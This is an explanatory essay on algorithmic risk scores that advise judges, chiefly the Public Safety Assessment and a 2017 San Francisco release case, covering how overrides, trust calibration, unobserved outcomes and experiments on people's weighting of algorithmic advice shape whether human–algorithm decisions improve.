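# Algorithms as advisers to judges, analysts and policymakers, and the trust they depend on

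## What advisory algorithms do and what it means to trust them

An advisory algorithm is a computer procedure that gives a score, a recommendation or a draft to a person, who then makes the final decision. Researchers call this arrangement hybrid decision-making. A judge setting bail may see a score for the chance that the defendant will miss court. Caseworkers who screen reports of child abuse may see a score for the danger to the child, and benefit agencies may receive lists of claims to check for fraud. Police forces, analysts who forecast elections and officials who draft policy with a language model (an AI system that writes text on request) also take advice from algorithms. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) describes a marked rise in these systems in policing, criminal sentencing and welfare. Hybrid decision-making works only if the person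 follows good advice and rejects bad advice, and it lasts only if the public accepts the resulting decisions.

### A release in San Francisco

On 4 July 2017 San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old on probation for a felony, for possessing a gun. A judge had to decide whether to release him while his case was pending. Her file included his result from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment instrument, or tool that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a bad outcome. Staff at the nonprofit San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project had completed the assessment. According to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*, Mims had six points, which put him in an orange zone that meant release with conditions. The prosecutor told the court that the assessment appeared to cover everything in his own file,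 and that Mims, if released, should report at least four times a week at first. On 11 July Judge Sharon Reardon released Mims under supervision.

Five days later, two people robbed and shot Edward French, a 71-year-old film scout, as he photographed the sunrise from Twin Peaks. A court eventually sentenced Mims and a companion to life without parole for the murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

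The six points were a mistake. KTVU found that Mims should have had two more for an earlier jail term in a neighbouring county. Eight points would have put him in the red zone, where the advice was not to release. According to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), the nonprofit's head told reporters that someone had miscounted the days Mims had spent in jail. The count mattered because the PSA gives those two points only for a past sentence of 14 days or more, according to *PSA Scoring Grids* from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers.

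### How the PSA arrives at a score

A foundation now called Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013. Its researchers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 American jurisdictions but could use only about half of them, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that maintains the tool. In the other half, the records were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail, and nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have been arrested again if released. This selective labels problem also arises whenever someone tries to check such a tool's predictions against what happened.

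The researchers kept nine of hundreds of candidate factors, covering age, the current charge and the person's record. They weighted these factors using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. They then rounded the results to make scoring easier, as one of the developers explained to Stanford Law School (2019). The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

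| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Past felony conviction | (as above) | 1 | (as above) |
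| Past violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

A conversion table turns the totals for missed court and for new arrest into two scores from 1 to 6. Four or more points in the last column raise a "violence flag". A 19-year-old with one felony conviction and another charge pending gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 points for new arrest, which converts to a score of 4. A past jail sentence adds two points, and the total of eight converts to a score of 5. If KTVU's six and eight are totals in the new-arrest column (the only one where past jail time counts), the error in Mims's file lowered his score from 5 to 4. The gun added no points, because the PSA treats an offence as violent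 only when the person causes or attempts to cause physical injury.

Anyone can do this arithmetic with a pencil, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires automated scoring to avoid human error. Automation would not have prevented the error in this case, because the sum was right for the facts that someone had typed in.

In the national data behind the tool, about 70 per cent of released people who scored 4 had no new arrest before their case ended, against 52 per cent of those who scored 5. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021), which tested the tool on 9,881 releases, found much lower figures of 38 and 32 per cent. The Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2021) gives 75 and 67 per cent. Some of these differences may come from how each place counts arrests and how long its cases stay open.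 Still, the score is better at ranking people than at estimating anyone's chances of arrest, and in San Francisco it ranked them only fairly well. Given one released person who was arrested again and one who was not, the new-arrest scale put the first higher about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The killing of Edward French therefore does not by itself show that the formula was wrong. Even the corrected score would have placed Mims in a group of whom, on the national figures, about half stay free of arrest.

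The PSA is simple, as most such tools are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that most of those in use rely on old statistical formulas. They found only one working tool that uses more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One reason may be that the inputs are few and plain, while newer methods improve most on older ones when the data are images, sound or text. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, said after the killing that these were algorithms "no one really understands". That is untrue of the PSA, which uses basic arithmetic, but it is a fairer description of COMPAS, a commercial rival whose owner publishes little about how it works.

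### Prediction, recommendation and decision

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use notation that separates the parts of such a case. Y is the outcome, for instance a new arrest. The algorithm predicts Y from recorded facts X, so its prediction is f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), because she also considers things that no database holds, U (remorse, a gang tattoo), and is affected by noise, ε (tiredness, the defendant's manner). Her decision D may also depend on matters outside any prediction, such as deterrence.

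Local officials draw up the table that turns the PSA's predictions into a recommendation for the judge. For a defendant who scores 5 for missing court and 5 for new arrest, City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* recommends a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases the person anyway. For the same scores, Montana's guide recommends release with check-ins at least twice a month, and money bail if the judge orders it. Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from rural California, recommends check-ins by phone.

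The prediction is identical in all three places, but officials differ in how much risk they will accept and how much supervision they can pay for. Skog and Lacoe write that such policies "are not empirically based". One county might refuse to recommend release above a 45 per cent chance of arrest, while another might release the same people under close supervision. A stricter policy produces more false positives, safe people whom the court treats as dangerous, and a looser one produces more false negatives, dangerous people whom the court treats as safe. Data can show how many of each to expect, but how many needless weeks in jail one prevented robbery is worth is a question of values, which officials answer implicitly when they draw up the table.

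In September 2017, two months after the killing, San Francisco officials changed the table but not the PSA's predictions. They added gun possession by a person barred from having a gun to the list of charges that produce "Release Not Recommended" regardless of the scores.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that maintains the PSA, prefers not to call the tool's output a "recommendation". According to its *Promoting Success*, the PSA "provides a score" and the judge makes the final decision. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls the entries in the local table "presumptive", a starting point from which a judge may depart. The guide now leaves out detention, which it treats as a legal question for a hearing. But judges do see recommendations, so the word is accurate. Monterey County's report form, which the county issued with APPR's 2020 scoring guide,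 lists conditions under the heading "Recommendation", and San Francisco kept its "Release Not Recommended" category after the project had dropped it.

A deeper problem is that a high score is not in itself a reason to act. Imai, Shin and colleagues, who ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, point out in *Triage Score* (2026) that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, not what bail would change. Among defendants with the same high score, some would be arrested again with or without cash bail, while for others bail would prevent the arrest, and for a few it might even cause one. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to tell these people apart, which the score doesn't do, so an accurate prediction can still support poor advice.

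The judge still makes the decision, and one that departs from the recommendation is called an override. The amount of other information available to the judge varies. In the Utah trial, judges decided from papers alone, with no hearing. They had the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest, the results of any record search they chose to run and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA report. When the report was included, its page of scores and recommendation made up a large part of what the judge had to read.

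### Three things that go by the name of trust

"Trust" in an algorithm can mean stated trust, which is how far people say they trust it in a survey or an interview, or reliance (also called behavioural trust), which is how far they let its advice change their decisions. People sometimes also use the word for whether the algorithm is any good. Stated trust and reliance can differ. A judge may tell an interviewer that she doesn't trust the scores and still release nearly everyone the algorithm marks for release, while her colleague may praise the tool and never open the report. A questionnaire would give a misleading picture of how much either judge relies on the algorithm.

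Whether a tool deserves trust depends on facts about the tool and the people who run it, not on how confident judges are in it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool may predict well and still do no better than unaided judges, or beat them in a side-by-side test and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive it as advice. The inputs also have to be right. In San Francisco the sheriff's office reviewed 22 assessments and put their accuracy at 98 per cent. The San Francisco Superior Court objected in its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) that the nonprofit had completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, and gave a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points. That margin is a worst case, which applies when accuracy is near one half, so the court overstated its point, but its concern about the sample size was sound. The 98 per cent figure presumably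 counts single answers, since no whole number of correct assessments out of 22 gives 98 per cent. If one assessment in fifty contained an error like the one in Mims's file, a random sample of 22 would miss every such case about 64 per cent of the time.

One of the two ways reliance goes wrong is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. Siddall described how judges might go along with a score even when the record points the other way, because the score is "couched in science" and they do not want to look capricious or have a higher court overturn them. The release of Mims may be an example. The record that contradicted the score was in the judge's packet, but neither she nor the prosecutor caught the discrepancy. However, the court declined to discuss the case, and the judge may have thought release reasonable on her own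 reading of the file.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative. Ignoring a poor tool is sensible, but a mediocre tool may still be better than what it replaces. San Francisco's public defender, Jeff Adachi, made this argument for the PSA, saying it was far from perfect but the alternative was money bail, which keeps people in jail because they are poor. The district attorney's office complained that staff had often miscalculated scores, but still preferred the PSA to an all-cash system.

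The goal is calibrated trust, which lies between these faults and means relying on each piece of advice as much as its quality warrants. How often a judge agrees with the tool does not show whether her trust is calibrated. Two judges may each override a quarter of recommendations, one when the file shows a wrong input or a fact the formula cannot take into account, and the other when she is tired. Only the first uses the advice well, though both agree with the tool equally often.

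Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019) observe in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, which also tests people's trust by experiment, that hybrid decision-making depends on the trust of two groups, the policymakers who receive the advice and the public. A judge can adjust an estimate after seeing a score, but citizens accept or reject the whole system of algorithmic advice, through elections, lawsuits, the press and the officials who answer to them. After French died, his sister held the judge as responsible as the killers, his partner called the release "insane", and a bail bondsman, whose trade the PSA threatens, called the tool a "Magic 8-ball".

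Officials can lose confidence too, and for reasons that have little to do with the formula. In June 2026 the San Francisco court announced that it no longer had confidence in its contract with the nonprofit that scores the PSA, mainly because it could not verify the nonprofit's figures on how released defendants had fared. It said the county's probation department should take over. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready* that by September the nonprofit had largely stopped taking new clients and no replacement was ready.

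Public trust is also more easily damaged by mistaken releases than by needless detentions, because only the mistaken releases are visible. When a court releases someone who then kills, reporters can look up the victim, the date and the risk score. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody, including the judge, can tell when a jailed defendant would have returned to court and harmed no one.

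## When a person and an algorithm decide better together than apart

Hybrid decision-making is worth the trouble only if the judge and the algorithm together decide better than either would alone. They can't if the judge always follows the algorithm or never does. Simple arithmetic shows when the pair does better, but the numbers it requires are hard to get.

### Why a judge and a score disagree

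In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, an algorithm uses only recorded facts (X), while a judge's decision also reflects unrecorded facts (U) and noise (ε). Overriding a score tends to improve the decision when the judge knows something the database lacks, such as that the defendant's employer has come to court and promised to drive him to his next hearing. It tends to make the decision worse when the judge is reacting to the defendant's slouch or to a long morning. A judge may also weigh the recorded facts differently from the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe bail judges who were too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people facing a serious one.

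Judges can find it hard to tell U from ε. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as U and demeanour as ε, but a judge has to infer remorse mostly from demeanour. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the study behind the finding about charges, concluded that a key problem seems to be judges treating noise as signal. They also trained a formula to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting crime, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges. The formula keeps the judges' usual way of weighing X and drops whatever was peculiar to each case, both U and ε. Since dropping both helped, the noise in those courts probably did more harm than the unrecorded facts did good.

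### Counting overrides

Suppose an algorithm gives yes-or-no advice in 1,000 cases and is right in 700. A judge overrides it in 300 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, either the judge or the algorithm is right in each of those 300 cases. If the judge is right in 120, the algorithm was right in the other 180, so the pair gets 700 − 180 + 120 = 640 cases right, fewer than the algorithm alone. If she is right in 180, the pair gets 700 − 120 + 180 = 760, more than the algorithm alone.

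More generally, let A be the number of cases that the algorithm gets right, k the number of overrides, and q the share of overrides in which the person is right. The pair then gets

A + qk − (1 − q)k = A + k(2q − 1)

cases right. The last term is positive only when q is above one half, so overriding raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. The overall accuracy of the tool does not enter into this condition at all.

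The more accurate the algorithm, the harder it is for a judge to improve the results by reversing its advice. If the algorithm is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, a judge who reversed its advice in 300 cases chosen at random would be right about 90 times. A judge who is right in 120 of 300 reversals is better than chance at spotting the algorithm's errors, but she still makes the results worse because more than half of her reversals are wrong. If the algorithm were right 90 per cent of the time, she would have to find its errors at five times the chance rate just to match its accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of bail judges in which only some did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

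The pair must also beat the judge alone. Suppose that, before seeing any advice, the judge would disagree with the algorithm in 400 cases and be right in 190 of them. Alone, she would get 680 cases right and the algorithm 700. Now she sees the advice and gives way in 100 of the 400 cases, only 10 of which she had right. She stands firm in the other 300 and is right in 180. The pair gets 760 right, more than either would alone, because she usually chooses correctly whether to give way.

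### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting correct decisions treats all errors as equal, which few courts do. Let a false positive (detaining someone safe) have weight 1 and a false negative (releasing someone dangerous) have weight c. The standard an override must meet then depends on whether it changes release to detention or detention to release.

| Override | If the judge is right | If the judge is wrong | Share that must be right |
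|---|---|---|---|
| Releases someone the tool would detain | avoids a false positive, saves 1 | causes a false negative, costs c | more than c/(1 + c) |
| Detains someone the tool would release | avoids a false negative, saves c | causes a false positive, costs 1 | more than 1/(1 + c) |

If a false negative does three times as much harm as a false positive, releasing people against the algorithm's advice reduces total harm only when the judge is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Detaining people against the advice reduces it when she is right more than 25 per cent of the time. Overrides can therefore raise both accuracy and harm, or lower both. Suppose a judge overrides the algorithm 300 times, and count each false positive as one unit of harm. If all the overrides are releases and 180 are right, she makes 60 more correct decisions than the algorithm, but prevents 180 units of harm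 and adds 360. If all are detentions and 120 are right, she makes 60 fewer correct decisions, but prevents 360 units and adds 180.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the same rule for a single decision. The judge should detain a defendant when the chance of a bad outcome after release is above c_I/(c_I + c_II), where c_I is the cost of a needless detention and c_II is the cost of a release that goes wrong. If these costs are 1 and 3, the threshold is 25 per cent.

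Whether a person or an algorithm decides better can depend on how much weight each kind of error gets. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this on interim data from a Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an algorithm that scores defendants' pretrial risk. They found that a judge alone is preferable to the PSA alone if a needless cash bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in a new arrest. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and no weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100, favoured the PSA.

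### Outcomes that nobody observes

Applying the override rule requires knowing how often the judge is right, and the records show this for only one kind of override. When she releases someone against the advice, later arrests and missed court dates show whether she was right, but when she detains someone against the advice, no one can observe what that person would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem, which D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes to the data coming from the same decision system that evaluators hope to improve.

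Evaluators can assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts, but this works only if the judge jails people for reasons unrelated to how they would behave. Suppose two men have identical records and the judge jails one of them because he threatened a witness in the corridor. Under the assumption, he is given the other man's risk, so her decision looks needless. The assumption amounts to saying that she has no useful unrecorded information, U, which is what the evaluation was supposed to test.

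Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency in the courts they studied. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and police rearrest 27 of them. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80, and police rearrest 20. If the stricter judge jails everyone the lenient one would, the ten extra people she jails account for the seven additional arrests, so their risk of rearrest is 70 per cent. The method gives no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jails, so for people like these the researchers had to run simulations under several assumptions about U.

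Ben-Michael and colleagues instead let chance decide whether the judge sees the advice. Suppose 1,000 defendants have judges who see it and 1,000 have judges who don't. Some unknown number in each group would stay out of trouble if released, and because chance formed the groups, that number is about the same in both. The records identify the ones judges release, but not the ones they detain needlessly. If judges with the advice release 530 of these people and judges without it release 500, the advice has cut needless detentions by about 30, whatever the total.

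This method requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. With it, researchers can learn whether advice reduced a judge's mistakes, but not how many she makes. No court in the trial let the algorithm decide alone, so they can calculate only a range of possible error rates for it. The range narrows when the judge and the algorithm mostly agree.

### Departures that are not mistakes

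Even a complete record would not show whether an override was an error, because the judge may not have been trying to predict anything. A sentencing judge may think a burglar unlikely to offend again and still jail him because the crime was grave, or to deter others. Anyone who counts overrides as errors would count this one, though she never disputed the prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A judge may also weigh errors differently from the officials who set the tool's recommendations. If they treat a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive, and she thinks the two equally bad, she will often deliberately depart from the tool's advice.

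This defence can excuse any override. Kleinberg and colleagues limited its scope by studying bail decisions where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Their findings are hard to explain by hidden aims. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as those at 48 per cent, and stricter judges jailed additional people from across the risk range instead of starting with the riskiest.

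Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with looser assumptions about what the judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Other aims may still explain many overrides, but some judges predict badly.

### Why average trust is not enough

A court that is unhappy with its judges' overrides may try to raise their trust in the tool. If training persuades the earlier judge, who is right in 120 of 300 overrides, to override half as often with the same rate of success, the pair improves from 640 right answers to 670. If she stops overriding altogether, it reaches 700, which is the algorithm's own result and the most that a general increase in trust can achieve. The same training would lower the result of the judge who is right in 180 of 300 overrides from 760 to 730. To do better than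 the algorithm, a judge has to trust it less in the cases where she is more likely to be right than it is.

To improve on an algorithm's advice, a person needs information that the tool lacks. The Utah judges who decided bail from papers had little such information beyond a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. A person also needs time, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that bail decisions take minutes. Too many warnings may use up that time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a model in which judges respond less to an algorithm's warnings as the warnings become more frequent, whether or not they are correct. The model is theoretical and is not a finding about courts, but it shows how judges' reliance on an algorithm could change for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

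Feedback may be the hardest requirement to meet. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted reoffending. Participants did fairly well in studies where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies without this feedback. A judge may hear about a released defendant only if he is arrested and brought back to court, and she never learns that a detention was needless. Her experience can therefore expose bad advice to release but almost never bad advice to detain, so even a conscientious judge might learn to distrust only the tool's advice to release.

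*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), reviewing earlier research, notes that people struggle to judge both a model's accuracy and their own. Explanations make them more willing to accept the model's advice, whether or not it is correct.

There may never be an outcome that shows whether a language model's policy advice was good. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose checking each recommendation by how well it survives changes to the question. They ask the model to choose between two options, repeat the question, and then reorder or reword the options. If the choice flips, the recommendation has no warrant. If it holds, they make the situation more specific and then extend it to related situations. The further the choice holds through these steps, the broader its warrant. Across 100 such questions, independent people tended to agree more with recommendations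 that had stronger warrant. The test therefore gives an official some evidence about a particular recommendation. But a bad recommendation can also survive these changes, and agreement among people is a weak substitute for knowing that the advice was good.

### Following the score for cover

So far the judge has only wanted the right answer, but she may also want to avoid blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden, who imagines a judge releasing someone with a high risk score who then commits a crime. Critics could easily blame her because the record would show that she overrode the score. Had she followed it, she could have pointed to it in her defense.

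McLaughlin and Spiess model this worry by adding a personal penalty, Δ, which the judge suffers when she releases someone against the advice and the release goes wrong. Her threshold for detention after a recommendation to detain becomes c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ). If c_I is 1, c_II is 3 and Δ is 2, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to about 17. A judge who puts the defendant's risk at 20 per cent after considering the advice would then detain him to protect her reputation, though she would release him if only the public consequences mattered.

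In this model, the larger Δ is, the more often the judge follows the advice and the more of her own information goes unused. This does the most harm in uncertain cases, and the harm can be so large that she would do better with no advice at all. When Δ is very large, fear keeps her from overriding unless she is sure, so nearly all her overrides turn out to be right. A very high success rate among her overrides may therefore mean that she overrides too seldom.

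McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the distorting recommendation less often and having the tool return "don't know" when it is least certain, so that the judge has no recommendation to use as cover or to go against. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Wisconsin data to work out when judges should see the PSA's advice, and found that they should see it only in cases with fairly high scores and the violence flag. The gain was small, about one fewer mistake per hundred cases.

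Some evidence from courts fits the blame argument. In Kentucky, bail judges already had risk predictions when a 2011 policy added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. If advice worked only by informing judges, this should have had no effect, because the predictions had not changed. Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, and argues that it let judges share the blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon after.

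Neither result proves that fear of blame was the cause. Judges also learned from the Kentucky recommendation what the state expected, and some may simply have complied. Interviews with judges in four large American courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), suggest that judges can also use scores as cover for punitive decisions, by citing them selectively. In a record of such cases, judges would appear to be following the tool even if they had decided before looking at the score.

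The argument may be wrong about how the public assigns blame, since Ozer and colleagues found in survey experiments that following an algorithm did not reduce the blame a judge received. But a judge who expects blame may act on that expectation even if it is wrong.

### Predicting danger and preventing it

The override rule has so far counted a release as a mistake if the person is arrested again, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. Imai and colleagues see the same flaw in risk scores. To fix it, they first sort defendants into four types: "safe" (no arrest with or without cash bail), "hopeless" (an arrest either way), "preventable" (cash bail prevents an arrest) and "backlash" (cash bail causes one). A triage score would estimate the chance that a person belongs to each type, and officials would rate how good or bad each decision is for each type.

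Two groups of defendants can have the same risk scores but call for opposite advice about cash bail. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, each with a 50 per cent chance of arrest if released without bail, and bail would cut arrests from 50 to 45 in one group and from 50 to 20 in the other. If officials consider a bail order one fifth as harmful as an arrest, ordering bail for everyone in a group does as much harm as 20 arrests. That is too much harm to prevent 5 arrests, but worth it to prevent 30. The framework can also count regret by treating bail for someone who would not have been arrested anyway as worse than bail that prevents an arrest, even though the records look the same because neither person is arrested.

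Defenders of ordinary risk scores can reply that the score was only one input, and that judging what bail would achieve is the judge's job. In the model's terms, the effect of bail on the defendant would be part of U. The reply is weaker where a local table turns the score into a recommendation, because the table goes straight from risk to action. The reply also assumes that judges can estimate the effect of bail, and they have even less chance to learn this from experience than to learn the risk itself.

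The more serious difficulty is practical, because nobody ever sees the same defendant both with and without bail. If bail cuts arrests from 50 to 45, there could be five preventable defendants, or ten preventable defendants and five backlash defendants, who are arrested only if bail is set. Imai and colleagues get round this by restricting how officials may value the outcomes, so that the calculation needs only the arrest rate under each decision, not the number of defendants who would be arrested under both. Officials would still have to state those values, and the researchers leave the work of eliciting them to future research. They have not built a working triage score. When they applied the framework to the Utah trial, it became less clear whether judges did better with or without the PSA, because the answer depended on the mix of defendant types as well as on how harsh the judges were.

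The framework also requires that, once researchers account for everything in their data, no hidden factor affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This was plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the same files the judges had used. At a live hearing the judge learns things that no file contains, so the requirement is much harder to defend. Those unrecorded facts, U, can make her overrides useful, so a triage score is easiest to estimate where the judge has least to add.

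## Experiments on how people weigh an algorithm's advice

Court records seldom show what a judge thought before she saw an algorithm's score, so researchers usually can't tell from them how much the score changed her view. In an experiment, they can ask people for an estimate, give them advice, and then ask again. They can also attribute the same number to a formula or to a person, to test which source people trust more.

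### How far an estimate moves

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A participant reads a short description of a defendant and estimates the chance that he will commit another crime, say 40 per cent. She then learns that an adviser puts it at 60 per cent, and may revise her answer. If she settles on 48, she has moved 8 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 8/20 = 0.4. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. The experimenters randomly assign each participant to be told that the adviser is an algorithm, a judge or a crowd. Since the advice is the same under each label, a difference in average weight between the groups should come from the label.

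The measure has some oddities. If the advice is 60, a participant who moves from 58 to 60 has a weight of 1, though she has hardly changed her mind. The weight is undefined for one who starts at 60, because the formula would divide by zero. Some researchers, including Waggoner and Kennedy (2022) in *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, ignore the direction of the change. Their formula gives a participant who drops from 40 to 32 in reaction to the advice a score of 0.4, the same as one who rises from 40 to 48. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, count such a drop as 0. Waggoner and Kennedy also report the distance between the final estimate and the advice, which is 12 points for the participant who rises to 48. This distance doesn't distinguish a participant who agreed with the advice all along from one who came round to it.

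How much weight advice deserves depends on its source. If two people are equally good at guessing and make different mistakes, each does best by moving halfway towards the other's guess, a weight of 0.5, because some of their errors cancel out. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only 30 to 35 per cent of the way. Advice that averages hundreds of guesses deserves a weight close to 1.

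Logg and colleagues tested how well people adjust for the accuracy of advice. Some participants received the guess of one person drawn from a pool of 314, and others received an algorithm's average of all 314 guesses. Participants gave the single person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's average a weight of 0.34. Although they relied more on the algorithm, they fell further short of the ideal weight with it, by 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person.

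### A judge, a crowd and a formula

In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, Kennedy and colleagues tested how members of the public weigh advice on two kinds of forecast that governments use, political events and repeat offending. People were quite trusting of algorithms compared with other advisers, even when they knew almost nothing about the algorithm or were told that humans were just as good at the task. In a national sample, participants gave a judge's forecast of reoffending about 7 per cent more weight than the average answer from a survey, and an algorithm's forecast about 6 per cent more weight than the judge's. If people favour an algorithm that they believe is no better than a person, its accuracy can't be the only reason.

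The same researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options whose features vary at random, so that their choices reveal how much each feature matters to them. Several of the features that scholars commonly worry about mattered little to the public. In a related conjoint experiment, Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, found that people consistently preferred algorithms described with terms associated with big data. They suggest that people take such terms as a sign of quality. That inference has some basis, since more data often improves predictions, but an agency or a vendor can add the terms to a brochure without improving the tool.

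Waggoner and Kennedy recruited 395 people online, paid each of them $2 and showed them real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each point on a scale of "need for cognition", roughly an appetite for learning and thinking, added about 0.09 to the additional weight that a participant gave an algorithm over a crowd, and about 0.05 to the additional weight for a judge.

Another result from this experiment is more worrying. Sometimes the advice was close to the defendant's actual score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, and sometimes the researchers picked it at random, but they found no difference in the results. Participants who have read only a few lines about a defendant have little means of telling a sound score from an arbitrary one, so however much they rely on the advice on average, they can't match their reliance well to its quality in each case.

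### What lawyers and police officers said and did

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2022 survey of 1,019 people with experience in law or policing, chosen because members of the public don't set bail or apply for warrants. About 42 per cent were lawyers or law students, 31 per cent had worked as paralegals and 29 per cent had worked in law enforcement, with some people in more than one group. Just under 3 per cent, or about 29 people, were judges.

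Respondents forecast whether defendants would commit another felony within two years, based on profiles listing sex, age, the charge, past convictions and any juvenile charges. They received advice from a survey of 286 "people like yourself", a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm built from thousands of past records. They gave the judge's advice about 12 per cent more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's about 6 per cent more than the judge's.

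The evidence that the professionals gave more weight to the algorithm than to the judge is weaker than the evidence that they gave it more weight than the survey. When the researchers measured the distance between final forecasts and the advice, forecasts were only about one point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, a difference that could easily be chance. The two measures may disagree because the weight of advice is a ratio, so small moves by people who started near the advice count heavily in it. On either measure, the professionals were at least as willing to take advice from an algorithm as from a judge. Their type of job made no significant difference, though the researchers left the participating judges out of that comparison because there were too few of them.

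Respondents discounted the advice of all three advisers, giving it less than half weight in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent in the national sample. Many cited their years in the job. One lawyer of nearly 40 years' standing was unimpressed by the experienced judge, because a judge in the lawyer's own district had been "in diapers" when the lawyer passed the bar. Such confidence was harder to justify here, where everyone had only the printed profile, than in a courtroom, where a lawyer learns things that no database holds. The survey of 286 people got the least weight, though it arguably deserved more than any single judge because averaging cancels errors.

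The respondents also explained in their own words whether they had trusted the advice, and some explanations did not match their forecasts. One distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating" but still gave it 4.5 per cent more weight than other sources of advice. Another thought algorithms unreliable about human behaviour but adopted the algorithm's forecasts completely. Two who said they had trusted it gave it 10 per cent less weight than average, and one who wrote that "Algorithms are good" ignored it. These hand-picked examples don't show how common the mismatch was, but Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier research that found little correlation between what people say about a computer system and whether they use it.

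A survey of judges can also mislead because judges may not know that they use algorithms. In interviews before the experiment, most legal professionals did not realise that tools they often used were algorithms, so a judge with a risk score in every file might say that she doesn't use algorithms.

In another part of the survey, respondents imagined being a judge whom investigators had asked for a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. An anonymous informant, an eyewitness looking through mugshots or a facial recognition program had identified the suspect, and each was "75% (probable) sure". Support for the warrant was about 5 per cent higher with the program or the eyewitness than with the informant. It was nearly identical for the program and the eyewitness, although eyewitness identification is notoriously unreliable. Some respondents who worried that the software was racially biased,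 or wanted more evidence, still said they would probably issue the warrant.

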